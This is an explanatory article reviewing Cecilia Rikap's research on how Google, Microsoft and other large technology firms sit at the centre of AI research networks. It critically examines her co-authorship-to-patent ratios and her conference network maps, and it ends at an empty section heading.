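# Cecilia Rikap's network analysis of Big Tech's centrality in AI research

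## Who Cecilia Rikap is and what she means by intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap is an economist at University College London (UCL) who studies how large companies come to control knowledge that many organisations produce. She uses records of scientific papers, patents and conferences to argue that Google, Microsoft and a few other very large technology companies (Big Tech) are at the centre of artificial intelligence (AI) research and steer its direction.

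Rikap is Associate Professor in Economics and Head of Research at UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She earned her doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires, worked as a researcher for CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and taught international political economy at City, University of London. Her field lies between that subject and the economics of innovation. She tried out her method on drug companies before turning to technology. *Amazon* (Rikap, 2022), a case study first published online in 2020, mapped the company's research partners. Later in 2020, she and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, a Danish economist known for his work on national innovation systems, examined Google, Amazon and Microsoft together in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* (Rikap and Lundvall, 2020). She published two books in 2021, one of them with Lundvall, and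 then a series of articles refining the theory. *The Rulers*, her book of August 2026, adds data on AI conferences and 112 interviews at the world's largest firms.

### Intellectual monopoly and intellectual rent

The phrase "intellectual monopoly" predates Rikap's use of it. In 2004 the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine applied it to the power of people who produce ideas to control what others do with them. The Italian economist Ugo Pagano later used it to name an era. Pagano (2014), in *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism*, argued that some firms now own, as part of their capital, much of the knowledge that production requires, and that this puts them above other firms and above their workers. He emphasized the TRIPS agreement of 1994, a trade treaty that spread strict patent and copyright rules around the world. Such a monopoly reaches further than ownership of a machine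 in one place, because exclusive rights over an idea shut out everyone, everywhere, who might have used it.

Cédric Durand and William Milberg then tied intellectual monopoly less closely to patent law. Their paper *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (2019) names four sources of it, only one of which is legal rights. A company that coordinates suppliers in many countries gains because it alone knows how their work fits together. A company that owns mainly designs and software can grow more cheaply than suppliers that own factories, because another copy of a program costs next to nothing. A company that gathers data in one place can use them to innovate faster than firms without them.

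Control of data matters most for Big Tech, though Rikap and Lundvall add that data is worth little until a company has the algorithms to learn from it. Their example is Microsoft, which for decades relied mainly on software patents and copyrights. From 2014 it prioritized mobile and cloud businesses (renting out computing power and software over the internet), which depend on data and AI.

Rikap adds an account of where the knowledge comes from. Boldrin and Levine's monopolist thought of the idea, but Rikap's need not have. *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime* (Rikap, 2024) defines an intellectual monopoly as a firm that systematically captures knowledge, often produced jointly with others and sometimes by others alone, and turns it into assets.

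Intellectual rent is the extra profit that such a firm earns from exclusive control of knowledge. Economists call income "rent" when it comes from controlling something scarce, as a landlord's does. Knowledge is not naturally scarce, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others. A firm can make it scarce, for example by patenting it or keeping it secret. Knowledge can also stay scarce because it is part of the staff's habits and experience and nobody has written it down.

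Ordinary innovators also earn a rent, but in the usual account they lose it once competitors copy them. Rikap's intellectual monopolist innovates again before the copying is complete. Profits from its last success pay for more research, which also makes it better at absorbing what others discover. Competitors fall behind and find each new step harder to imitate, until the monopolist's temporary advantage becomes lasting.

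Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and Intellectual Monopoly in Contemporary Capitalism*, observed that hardly anyone had tried to measure this rent using individual firms' accounts, and they attributed this to the difficulty of defining rent precisely. That seems right, because profit from better engineering and profit from shutting others out appear on the same line of a company's accounts. Rikap reworked Amazon's accounts, treating research spending as an investment instead of a cost, and found healthy margins where the company's annual reports had low or negative ones. Her calculation cannot show how much of the profit came from exclusive control.

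An intellectual monopoly also differs from a large share of a product market. *Capitalism as Usual?* (Rikap, 2023) treats monopoly as a relation between those who have something and those who need it and must do without. Oil companies and Big Tech companies both have monopoly power in this sense, but oil companies control a resource, while technology companies control knowledge, which every line of production needs. A technology company's power can therefore extend to markets in which it sells nothing. *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems* (Rikap, 2022) gives the example of the iPhone, whose screen Apple changed weeks before the launch. Managers at Foxconn, the contractor that assembled the phones, woke workers in the middle of the night to meet the new requirements. Apple has no share of the contract assembly market. Rikap attributes its hold over Foxconn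 to its exclusive knowledge of how to integrate the whole chain of production, although a sceptic could say that any customer of Apple's size would get the same service.

In practice the two kinds of monopoly often go together. Google had about 90 per cent of internet search when Rikap and Lundvall wrote, and those searches supplied the data that kept its search engine ahead. The distinction still affects policy, because an authority that looks only at prices and market shares could miss a firm's control over knowledge. Rikap and Lundvall want competition authorities to regulate both kinds of monopoly.

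### The corporate innovation system

Rikap calls such a firm and the organisations around it, taken together, a corporate innovation system. Ove Granstrand, a Swedish economist, introduced the term in 2000 for all the actors, activities, resources and institutions that are "in some sense important for the innovative performance of a corporation", or of a group of companies, universities and agencies that work together.

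Rikap and Lundvall narrowed the concept to systems centred on a single firm, leaving out those that form around a group, and made dominance part of the definition. The central firm organises the system, sets the general direction of research and the results it wants, and appropriates most of the knowledge. The other members keep some freedom in how they work, and they bear much of the risk that a project will fail. Such a system builds up over time. A company may bring in a university for one project. If the university returns for further projects in the same technology, it becomes part of a lasting network. The system consists of all such networks and the company's own laboratories.

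A drawback of writing dominance into the definition is that calling a university a member of Amazon's system already says that Amazon dominates it. With Granstrand's version, a researcher could list a company's partners first and ask afterwards whether anyone had the upper hand. Rikap is quick to assign membership in her 2022 article on value chains, where she counts Amazon's most frequent co-authors as members because frequent joint papers indicate an established relationship. The papers do indicate such a relationship, but they don't show who organises it.

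Rikap and Lundvall wanted a new concept because they thought existing ones left out who gains from shared knowledge. One of these was the global value chain, the series of firms in different countries that together make one product, usually under the direction of a lead firm. Scholars of value chains study power and the unequal division of value, but Rikap and Lundvall think most of them assume that the lead firm keeps research in-house and outsources only manufacturing, and so overlook the knowledge that outsiders contribute.

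The literature on innovation ecosystems has a different gap. An innovation ecosystem consists of everyone around an innovation whose products make each other more useful, as apps and phones do. Scholars of ecosystems concentrate on how the parts fit together and pay less attention to how the participants divide the value and knowledge. Rikap and Lundvall also point out that the biggest technology companies run several platforms at once, and that these companies' work with universities often doesn't involve complementary products.

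They call the unequal division "knowledge predation", meaning that a dominant firm takes most of the gains from knowledge that others helped to produce. The word "predation" goes back to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it for a direct show of superior force. In Rikap's account, a young company collects rent from its own breakthrough without preying on anyone. She speaks of predation only once the company's lead is secure and it can hand parts of its research to outsiders while still collecting most of the proceeds. Her main evidence is a comparison between companies' shared papers and their shared patents.

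"Predation" is a harsh word for conduct that may not involve theft or breach of contract. Rikap and Lundvall themselves cite interviews that Gabriel Popkin published in *Nature* in 2019 with academics who took money from technology companies. The grants were usually small but meaningful to the researchers, and one Amazon call drew more than 800 applications for 49 awards. The companies usually did not share profits from products that grew out of the research, and they gave no access to internal data.

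In a hypothetical case, a university group devises a method for predicting what a person will want next from their last few searches. Engineers at a search company help test it, and the two teams write a paper that is free to read. A small competitor reads it the same week. But the method works well only after training on billions of real searches, which the company has but does not share, and the training takes more computing power than the competitor or the university can afford. The company also has a search engine and an advertising business, where slightly better predictions bring in money immediately. A year later, the academics' paper is widely cited and the company earns more from advertising.

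Rikap would call the extra earnings intellectual rent and their unequal division predation, although nobody hid anything. (Real papers may be less open than this one. Rikap cites a 2020 report which found that only 15 per cent of articles on AI disclosed their code.) But her definition of predation also includes the dominant firm planning what the others do. If the academics had picked their problem before they met the engineers, the company would earn just as much without having steered their research.

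### Building a co-authorship network

Rikap finds such collaborations on a large scale by using the affiliations listed under authors' names. For the Amazon study, she used Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, to collect every paper up to 2018 with an author at Amazon or one of its subsidiaries. Each organisation is a point on a map, and a link joins any two that appear on the same paper. A paper with authors at Amazon, a university in Seattle and a university in Beijing gives three links, one for each pair. Larger points represent organisations that shared papers with Amazon more often. To keep the map legible, Rikap drew only Amazon and its 49 most frequent partners.

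Rikap also had to choose which links to draw, because every paper in the collection has an Amazon author and a map of raw counts would link every organisation to Amazon. She used a chi-square measure, which favours established partnerships over occasional ones. Such measures generally compare the number of papers two organisations share with the number expected by chance. If one university appears on 100 papers out of 1,000 and another on 50, chance would put them together on about five (100 × 50 ÷ 1,000), so thirty shared papers would make a strong link and six would hardly count. On the resulting map, some organisations connect to Amazon only through a third organisation, because it also had an author on all their papers with Amazon. Rikap calls this third organisation a bridge institution.

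Rikap used the same method to map Microsoft's partners from 2012 to 2021. She found that Microsoft's staff wrote papers with people at 4,516 other organisations. The 150 most frequent partners fall into seven loosely connected clusters, with computer science in the middle and smaller groups around subjects such as genetics and surgical robotics. Only 473 organisations shared ten or more papers with Microsoft. The rest, about nine in ten, averaged less than one paper a year with the company, and it is hard to see most of them as members of a system that Microsoft organises.

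These maps are easy to misread. Each company is in the middle of its map because the researcher collected that company's papers, and the same would be true of a minor firm. The points also represent very different kinds of institution. The University of California was the most frequent co-author of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Rikap and Lundvall's lists, but it is a system of ten campuses under one name. A single researcher with a double affiliation (a post at a university and another at a company) can create a link alone. Links also have no direction, since a list of affiliations doesn't show who proposed the project, who paid for it, or who would otherwise have done something else.

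### Three claims that need separate evidence

Rikap argues that the companies collaborate widely with universities and other organisations, hold central positions in the network of AI research, and steer the field. Lists of co-authors are enough to test the first claim. But a company could have thousands of partners and still be marginal in a field of tens of thousands of organisations. Testing whether the companies are central therefore requires papers from the whole field, including the many that involved no company, and a measure of how important each organisation's position in the network is.

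Steering is harder to establish, because a company might become central simply by employing people academics want to write papers with. Evidence of steering would have to show that academics choose different questions or methods than they otherwise would have. Rikap wrote in 2022 that intellectual monopolies influence, and to some extent set, the dominant research agendas in the disciplines that matter to them. She cited a 2021 study by Testoni and colleagues, which was about large drug companies and biomedical research.

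## How Big Tech's shared papers compare with its shared patents

Rikap's main evidence of knowledge predation is that big technology companies write most of their papers with outsiders but own nearly all of their patents alone. She reasons that if outsiders help produce the knowledge and the company gets the legal rights, the company has taken most of the gains.

Rikap and Lundvall compared the papers and patents that Google, Amazon and Microsoft shared with other organisations. They took each company's papers up to 2019 from Web of Science and its patents up to 2017 from Derwent Innovation, a patent database. Microsoft had written papers with more than 4,000 organisations, Google with almost 2,400 and Amazon with more than 750. Far fewer organisations co-owned patents with them. Amazon shared 13 of its 10,063 patents with other companies and none with universities. Microsoft shared 161 of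 its 76,109 patents, 150 with companies and 11 with universities. Google shared three with Stanford University. Otherwise the companies generally patented alone or with their own employees as co-owners.

Rikap and Lundvall measured this gap with the co-authorship to co-ownership ratio, which is the share of a company's papers written with outsiders divided by the share of its patents owned with outsiders. A company that shares papers and patents equally often has a ratio of 1, and one that shares papers more often has a higher ratio.

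| Company | Papers | Written with outsiders | Patents | Owned with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% | 873 |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% | 391 |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% | 274 |

The paper's table lists the ratios as 87,257, 39,132 and 27,429, a hundred times what the division gives, perhaps because a percentage sign was left out. All three companies wrote around eight in ten papers with outsiders, so their ratios differ almost entirely because of the tiny percentages of patents they shared. Amazon shared 13 of its 10,063 patents, or 0.13 per cent, and using that figure instead of 0.1 lowers its ratio from 873 to 675. One more shared patent would lower it to 627. The table therefore doesn't establish that Amazon is three times as predatory as Google.

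Rikap and Lundvall listed each company's ten most frequent co-authors from 2014 to 2019. The University of California, the University of Washington, MIT and Carnegie Mellon are on all three lists. Google's list adds Stanford, Harvard, Illinois and New York University, and Amazon's adds Georgia Tech, Texas and the Indian Institute of Technology. Microsoft's is the most international, with the University of London, ETH Zurich and two Chinese universities as well as Stanford. The remaining co-authors are technology companies. Microsoft is Amazon's second most frequent co-author and Google's third, and IBM is on both their lists. Rikap and Lundvall see this as cooperation between intellectual monopolies on big, costly projects. But a paper that Amazon wrote with Microsoft counts the same in the ratio as one it wrote with a Brazilian university, so Amazon's high ratio partly reflects work with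 a company that is clearly not its prey.

*The knowledge base of Big Tech* (Mendonça, Silva and Damásio, 2025) independently supports the finding about papers. It covers 52,745 papers from 1977 to 2023, drawn from Scopus, another publications database, and includes Apple and Facebook. Each of the five companies wrote between 82 and 85 per cent of its papers with outsiders. Apple published the least, but its share of joint papers was among the highest, so a high share doesn't mean that a company is open about its research. Joint work may be more likely to be published because academics need publications, while companies can keep in-house results private. Mendonça and colleagues did not study what the companies gained from publishing.

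### A worked example: Microsoft from 2012 to 2021

In the slide presentation *Evolution of competition and market concentration in the digital economy*, Rikap recalculated the ratio for Microsoft using newer data. From 2012 to 2021, Microsoft published 15,170 papers, 13,343 of them (88 per cent) with outsiders. It had 35,233 patents and shared 518 of them (1.47 per cent). The shared percentage was therefore about 60 times as high for papers as for patents.

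That is far below the earlier 391 because of the patent data. With the same papers but the older patent count (161 shared out of about 76,000), the ratio would be about 415, seven times as high. The older count covered everything up to 2017. If Rikap used the same rules both times, Microsoft shared at most 161 patents before 2018 and at least 357 in the next four years, which would be a sharp increase. Otherwise, the two searches counted patents or co-owners differently. Either way, universities got few of the shared patents. Rikap's 2023 article found that the University of Washington shared the most with Microsoft, with two.

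The ratio also depends on how many patents a company has relative to its papers. Microsoft had about 26 joint papers for every joint patent (13,343 ÷ 518) and 2.3 patents for every paper (35,233 ÷ 15,170), which multiply to give the same 60. If Microsoft had shared one patent for every joint paper, its ratio would still have been 2.3. That would have been generous, since many papers contain nothing to patent. Amazon had twelve patents for every paper in the 2020 study, so its ratio would have been 12 under the same assumption. A company that patents heavily in-house will therefore score above 1 even if it shares patents generously with its partners.

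### Alibaba and Tencent

Lundvall and Rikap (2022), in *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, compared the three American companies with Alibaba and Tencent. Up to 2019, Alibaba had published 685 papers with 427 organisations, involving 33 countries, and Tencent had published 643 with 366 organisations, involving 26 countries. Lundvall and Rikap concluded that both were less global than the American companies, whose papers involved between 53 and 111 countries. Part of the gap is because Google and Microsoft publish so much more. Amazon is a fairer comparison because it had only 824 papers, and it still had 766 partners in 53 countries.

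These partner counts are rough. Lundvall and Rikap counted 3,397 partners for Google, over 40 per cent more than in their 2020 study, although the number of papers was the same. They may have merged variant spellings of organisations' names differently in the two studies.

The Chinese companies looked more international than the American ones in co-authorship between the two countries. About 37 per cent of Alibaba's papers and 30 per cent of Tencent's had a co-author based in the United States. Only 5 per cent of Google's papers and 9 per cent of Amazon's had a co-author based in China, though Microsoft, with its long history there, reached 24 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent both had laboratories in the United States, so some of the American co-authors may have been their own staff. Like the American companies, both still worked mostly with universities in their own country.

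Lundvall and Rikap also checked who was listed last on each paper, since in science and engineering the last author is usually the project's supervisor. This is better evidence of who organises research than a count of partners. The last author was from Alibaba on 56 per cent of its papers and from Tencent on 51 per cent of its papers. For papers with an author outside China, the figures fell to 45 and 37 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent therefore often led the research, but on most of their international papers the last author came from elsewhere.

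Patents followed the American pattern. In her 2024 article, Rikap reported that none of the five companies shared more than 0.3 per cent of its patents, although her newer count for Microsoft is about five times that. Zhejiang University was one of Alibaba's three most frequent co-authors. The two developed an AI video-editing tool together in 2018 and agreed in 2020 to build a joint research institute, but by May 2021 they had not applied for any joint patents. The university may still have patented work on its own, which the ratio leaves out. Lundvall and Rikap note that universities and public research institutes include China's most active applicants for AI patents.

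### Whether a high ratio shows predation

Inferring predation from a high ratio requires assuming that the company's patents came out of the joint research. Rikap and Lundvall say that the companies hold rights which "at least in part derive from R&D conducted with other organizations", but they compared totals and did not trace particular papers to particular patents. Microsoft's joint papers include work on genetics and women's studies, and a patent on, say, a way of cooling servers would not derive from either.

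Papers and patents also follow different customs. Joint papers are normal in science, and Mendonça and colleagues found that the average number of authors on these companies' papers rose from about three in 2000 to more than seven in 2022. Longer author lists are more likely to include someone who works elsewhere. Sharing ownership of a patent can also be a much greater sacrifice than sharing authorship of a paper.

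*Shared Ownership of Intangible Property Rights* (2017) found that the legal rules on licensing by co-owners affect whether partners share ownership of patents at all. If each owner may license the invention freely, one could license it to the other's competitor. Bocconi University's *The Good and the Bad of Sharing Patents* adds that unlimited licensing rights can discourage companies from starting joint research. A company might therefore insist on owning a patent alone and compensate its partner with, for example, a research grant or a licence. The ratio does not show whether a partner was compensated fairly or got nothing.

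It is also hard to say whether a ratio of 60 or 400 is high without knowing what other organisations score. Rikap and Lundvall calculated the ratio for three companies that they already considered intellectual monopolies, and gave no baseline from universities, smaller firms or ordinary large companies. A university could easily have a high ratio without preying on its partners. If it wrote 70 per cent of its papers with outsiders and shared 5 per cent of its patents (invented figures), it would score 14.

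The drug industry is the nearest thing to a comparison in Rikap's work. Her 2024 article summarises her earlier research, which found that Roche, Novartis and Pfizer wrote papers with hundreds of other organisations but patented related discoveries in their own names alone. This links the patents to the joint research more closely than total counts of papers and patents can. But these companies are also giants that Rikap regards as intellectual monopolies, so they can't show how an ordinary firm's shared papers and patents would compare.

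*Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, a 2021 Social Europe article by Rikap and Cédric Durand, compares the drug and tech industries. Its drug example is remdesivir, a Covid-19 treatment that Gilead patented and that, according to the article, came entirely from university research funded by the US government. Readers can check the product, the research behind it and the company that profited. For Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the article gives only the overall shares of joint papers and patents.

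The patent counts support the narrower claim that universities working with these companies very rarely own patents jointly with them. The counts don't show whether the universities lose out as a result.

### Who gains from open research

Competitors can freely use the research in a published paper, unlike a patented invention. In *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes breaking up the big technology companies, argues that traditional companies kept virtually all their research to themselves, while Big Tech publishes thousands of papers a year and gives away valuable tools. Google DeepMind used its AlphaFold system to predict the structures of 200 million proteins and released the predictions free of charge. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative, a non-profit organisation, now uses AlphaFold in work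 on diseases that offer drug companies little profit. Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch are free software for building AI systems, and ITIF reports that 80 per cent of research papers at major conferences use PyTorch.

Some of these benefits are large, but none of them affects the ratio. ITIF concedes that the companies keep a good deal of research secret because their products depend on it. It does not measure how the gains from the research they publish are divided. The figure it gives for the economic value of openness is for open data in general, which it says adds 0.5 per cent of GDP a year.

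Rikap replies that open results most benefit those with the complementary assets needed to make money from them, such as data, computing power and customers. Rikap and Lundvall accept that everyone has equal access to open knowledge in principle, but they argue that Big Tech has specialised in the infrastructure that turns this knowledge into private assets.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is her clearest case. In 2018, about 19,000 people contributed to Microsoft's code editor on GitHub, a code-sharing platform that Microsoft bought that year. According to Rikap and Lundvall, Microsoft had only 7,700 developers registered on the whole platform, so at least 11,300 of the contributors were outsiders. Microsoft could build the result into larger products whose other parts it kept private. Rikap also points out that a popular free tool can become the standard way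 of writing code, which draws more developers to the company's platforms. Google gained similarly from Kubernetes, a free system for running many programs at once, which helped it sell cloud services to smaller companies.

ITIF and Rikap could both be right, since AlphaFold can help a charity find drugs and still be worth more to Google. Rikap's reply is plausible, but it makes her patent figures less important. If data and computing power decide who profits, a university could co-own every patent from its work with Google and still be unable to build a competing search engine. Google's ratio would fall, but it would still take most of the gains.

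## Where Google and Microsoft stand in the network of AI conference papers

Rikap analysed papers from leading AI conferences, including papers with no company author, to find out where the companies stand in AI research as a whole. She reported the results in a working paper, *Same end by different means* (Rikap, 2023), then a journal article, *Varieties of corporate innovation systems* (Rikap, 2024). In her account, Google and Microsoft hold the most central positions in the network of organisations doing frontier AI research.

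### How Rikap built the conference map

AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few selective annual conferences. Rikap chose the 14 she considered most prestigious, including NeurIPS, the main conference on machine learning, and used Scopus to collect the presentations from 2012 to 2020. She divided these years into periods, the last from 2018 to 2020. The starting year suits her question because *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which followed 57 computer science conferences, found that company participation began to grow faster at AI conferences than at the others only after 2012.

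In the July 2023 article *Who learns and who profits in the era of AI?*, Rikap explains that the map shows the organisations that presented most often at the 14 conferences. Links again represent joint papers, but unlike her maps of single companies, this one was not built around any company.

Rikap draws her maps with CorText, an online tool for network analysis. Her 2024 report for the British think tank Common Wealth, *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, gives the settings she used for a different map, of investors in AI start-ups. For that map, she kept the 150 investors that appeared most often, chose the links with the chi-square measure, and used the Louvain algorithm to find clusters of investors with many links among themselves. She also left the less frequent partners out of her Amazon and Microsoft maps. She probably made the conference map in a similar way,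 although its cut-offs may differ.

Scopus may have gaps in its coverage of AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) searched it for ten top AI conferences and could match only seven. The missing three were NeurIPS, a computer vision conference (ECCV) and a web conference (WWW). According to Common Wealth, Google had more papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 than any other organisation. If Rikap's search also missed NeurIPS, her map may understate Google's position.

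### Betweenness, and what happens when weak links disappear

Rikap writes that Google and Microsoft played the most important intermediary role from 2018 to 2020. She means that they could influence organisations they had never worked with, through partners or partners of partners. The usual measure of such a position is betweenness, which for an organisation G is:

betweenness of G = sum, over all pairs (s, t) of other organisations, of σ(s,t through G) ÷ σ(s,t)

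Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s,t through G) is the number of those that pass through G. If a pair has two shortest paths and G is on one of them, the pair adds a half to G's score.

Suppose G has written papers with three universities, A, B and C, and C has also written papers with a fourth, D. The four universities form six pairs.

| Pair | Shortest path | Through G? | Through G once A and B write together? |
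|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A–G–B | Yes | No |
| A and C | A–G–C | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | A–G–C–D | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | B–G–C | Yes | Yes |
| B and D | B–G–C–D | Yes | Yes |
| C and D | C–D | No | No |

G lies between five of the six pairs. Once A and B write a paper together, they are linked directly and G's score falls to four, even though G keeps all its partners.

Suppose that A and B had written one paper together, while each wrote thirty with G. Someone who dropped weak links to make the map readable would delete the link between A and B, and G would score five again. This can make a hub look more necessary than it is. Leaving out small organisations can do the same. A small college that worked with both A and B would have given them a second route, and G would have earned only half a point for that pair.

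Betweenness can also produce a different ranking from a count of partners. After A and B write together, A and C have two partners each. But A lies between no pairs, while C lies between three, because everyone else can reach D only through C.

It therefore matters which measure of centrality is used, but Rikap names none in the Common Wealth report or her 2023 article. She gives no scores and instead describes where the companies appear on the plotted network. Her description may well be right, but it doesn't show how far the two companies were ahead of, say, Carnegie Mellon University. A small lead could disappear with a different cut-off.

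### Google's position and Microsoft's

According to Rikap, Google and Microsoft gave the most presentations, wrote papers with the most organisations and held the most prominent positions on the network map. Amazon, Meta and several large Chinese technology companies were less prominent but became more central over the years.

Google's position looks different in an independent study, *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The study took papers from leading AI conferences that had both company and university authors, and linked organisations only if they shared more than five of these papers. Microsoft's laboratories have strong ties to universities in the resulting network, but Google and Meta don't appear at all, even though both published many papers with academics. Presumably they spread these papers across many universities and rarely wrote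 more than five with any one.

A cut-off can therefore remove a hub from the map as well as make one look more central than it is. The way the study counted names may also have lowered Google's standing. It lists Microsoft, Microsoft Research and Microsoft Research Asia separately, and if it split Google's laboratories in the same way, each would have been less likely to reach six papers with one partner. Microsoft, however, stayed on the map despite being split. It has a strong position under both methods, while Google's position depends on how much weight the map gives to occasional partnerships.

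Rikap also cites work by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that Microsoft and Google were the most influential organisations in AI research, judging by how often other researchers cited them. This measure doesn't depend on co-authorship, and a company could be cited often without having any outside partners. The finding is therefore good evidence that both companies were prominent, but not that they were intermediaries.

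### Microsoft as the bridge to China

Rikap also found that Microsoft connected the Western and Chinese parts of the network. It regularly wrote papers with Alibaba, Tencent and leading Chinese universities, and with major Western organisations that seldom worked with Chinese ones.

More recent data support her finding about Microsoft. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported on a study by alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers. Since 2018, Microsoft had co-written at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations, more than any other company. Meta had co-written at least 28, and Google, Apple, Intel and Salesforce had also worked with Chinese organisations. Microsoft is therefore the largest link between American and Chinese research, but not the only one. Alibaba's and Tencent's papers also have American co-authors, although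 many of those links may have been too weak or scattered to appear on a map of the most frequent presenters.

Part of the bridge is inside Microsoft. Of the company's papers from 2012 to 2021 that Rikap mapped, 48 per cent had an address in Redmond, its American headquarters, and 20 per cent had one in Beijing, where Microsoft Research Asia is based. If a researcher in Beijing writes a paper with Tsinghua University and a colleague in Redmond writes one with MIT, a map with a single point for Microsoft shows a path from Tsinghua to MIT, even if the two colleagues have never met. With a separate point for each laboratory, the path would exist only if the laboratories also wrote papers with each other. Rikap has good reason to treat them as one, because they have the same owner and managers can move results between them. But that reason depends on how Microsoft is organised, which cannot be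 confirmed from the conference papers.

### Four strategies

In her 2024 article, Rikap labels each of the four American companies by how it produces AI with others and profits from the results.

Rikap calls Google's strategy "university" because the company concentrates on fundamental research and is central to the field, as a leading university would be. Google also protects its results, and patents seem to matter more to it than to the other companies. By Rikap's count, it had bought 17 AI companies since 2012, compared with Microsoft's 10 and Amazon's 5. Yet she found that these efforts weren't bringing Google clear business advantages. This fits poorly with her theory that a central firm should be well placed to collect intellectual rent. Her verdict may partly reflect when she was writing, soon after the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had put Google under pressure.

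Rikap calls Microsoft's strategy "frenemy" because its innovation system includes Chinese organisations and direct competitors. Microsoft had also come to prefer investing in start-ups to buying them. In 2021 it was among the top five investors in 80 AI start-ups, compared with 35 for Google and 19 for Amazon. It invested in OpenAI, which also sells to Microsoft's rivals, so Microsoft can earn money from customers who would hesitate to buy from it directly.

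Rikap uses the label "secrecy" for Amazon, which takes in as much outside knowledge as it can and lets out as little as possible. This is her explanation for why Amazon presents less at conferences than the other companies. If she is right, Amazon's modest place in the network is a poor measure of how much it gains from other people's research, since a company could send engineers to conferences and use what they learn without presenting anything.

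Facebook (now Meta) had the narrowest system of the four, and Rikap calls its strategy "application-centred". It developed AI mainly for its own platforms. Its research stood out for action recognition, in which a program identifies what people in a video are doing.

The labels usefully describe how differently the companies behave, but they also make the theory harder to test. The working paper's title presents the strategies as different means to the same end, so publishing a lot (Google) and publishing little (Amazon) both count as ways of appropriating knowledge. It is hard to think of a publication record that would count against the theory.

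### How much the choice of conferences and size explain

Papers with company authors were a minority even at prestigious conferences. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) measured the share of papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, with an author at one of the 100 largest technology companies. At two of the field's main conferences, the share rose from 5 per cent in 2013–2015 to 20 per cent in 2019–2021 (ACL) and from 3 per cent to about a quarter within a decade (EMNLP). This growth matches the rise that Rikap reports.

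The companies' share is probably smaller still among all AI papers, many of which appear in journals and at less selective conferences. Laboratories with plenty of staff and computing power have an advantage at elite conferences. Rikap reasonably chose these conferences to study the frontier, but her results apply to organisations that do well at those 14 events, not to AI research in general.

This choice does not seem to affect the top of the company ranking much. In *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted companies' AI publications of all kinds. Microsoft came first and Google second, followed by IBM, Facebook and Samsung.

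The choice of conferences could matter more to the other companies. CSET's *Where Are Companies Publishing AI Papers* found that between 2010 and 2020 companies published more papers at conferences open to many kinds of AI, such as AAAI and ICML, than at the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. A list with more vision conferences would favour companies that specialise in images.

Size is a more serious difficulty. An organisation that writes ten times as many papers as another will usually have more partners and lie on more shortest paths, even if its researchers choose co-authors at random. Long author lists add to the effect, because a paper by people at ten organisations creates 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while a paper by people at two creates only one.

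*What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship among individual researchers in 200 papers, gave each link a weight of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors. A link from a two-author paper counts as 1, and a link from a ten-author paper counts as 1/3. According to the study, the shape of such a network is sensitive to which papers are included.

A researcher could test whether Google's central position results from its size by shuffling the co-authors at random many times while keeping each organisation's number of papers the same. If Google's betweenness were no higher in the real network than in the shuffled ones, its size would explain its position, and the network would add little to a plain count of papers. Google would still be important, since a large laboratory trains and employs many people.

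### From a central position to control

Some accounts of Rikap's findings go well beyond what the network shows. An article published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites the conference data as evidence that a handful of American and Chinese companies "control the whole AI field". Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of *The Rulers*, describes knowledge as flowing one way, from universities and smaller firms to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A co-authorship network cannot show this, because links between co-authors have no direction.

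Betweenness suggests control most strongly when whatever moves through a network has to follow its links. If two offices can only telephone each other through one exchange, the owner of the exchange can cut them off. Published research doesn't have to follow the links between collaborators. A student can read a Google paper the day it appears without knowing anyone who has worked with Google, and two universities can read each other's papers without having a common partner. Some things, such as job recommendations and advice on which experiments failed, do pass mainly between people who work together. An intermediary could have real influence over these, but conference papers don't record them.

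### Whether the map still holds

Rikap's last period ended in 2020, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have since become leading AI developers. They would be hard to place on a co-authorship map, because a paper whose authors all work for one organisation creates no links to others, however important it is. Rikap notes in the Common Wealth report that OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model had 276 authors, all of them employees. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanked Microsoft staff who had contributed to GPT-4, but a co-authorship map does not include acknowledgements.

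Conference papers also represent less of some companies' work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* started from papers at top conferences and followed citations two steps outwards, because some key AI companies don't publish directly at conferences. This method still misses work that companies never publish.

In Rikap's view, the rise of new developers extends the power of the companies that were already central. She calls OpenAI a "satellite" of Microsoft, which invested in it and supplied the computing power to train its models, and she points out that Google backs Anthropic. She may be right, but this argument relies on investment and cloud contracts instead of co-authorship. Microsoft could have a great deal of influence over OpenAI even if the conference map were out of date.

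Rikap uses conference data again in *The Rulers*, although the publisher's description of the book does not say which years the data cover. Her slides for *Planning (AI) innovation*, which include figures from April 2025, still use the map for 2018 to 2020. In *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), a Green European Journal interview about the book, she says that Google and Microsoft have the largest capacity to control universities and public research organisations working at the frontier of AI. She accepts that Meta, Nvidia and companies in other sectors also do joint research with outsiders, so joint research does not distinguish Google and Microsoft from them. Her case for their special position in academic AI therefore depends on the conference network, and the map she was showing in 2025 ends almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

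## Whether these firms have captured academic AI research

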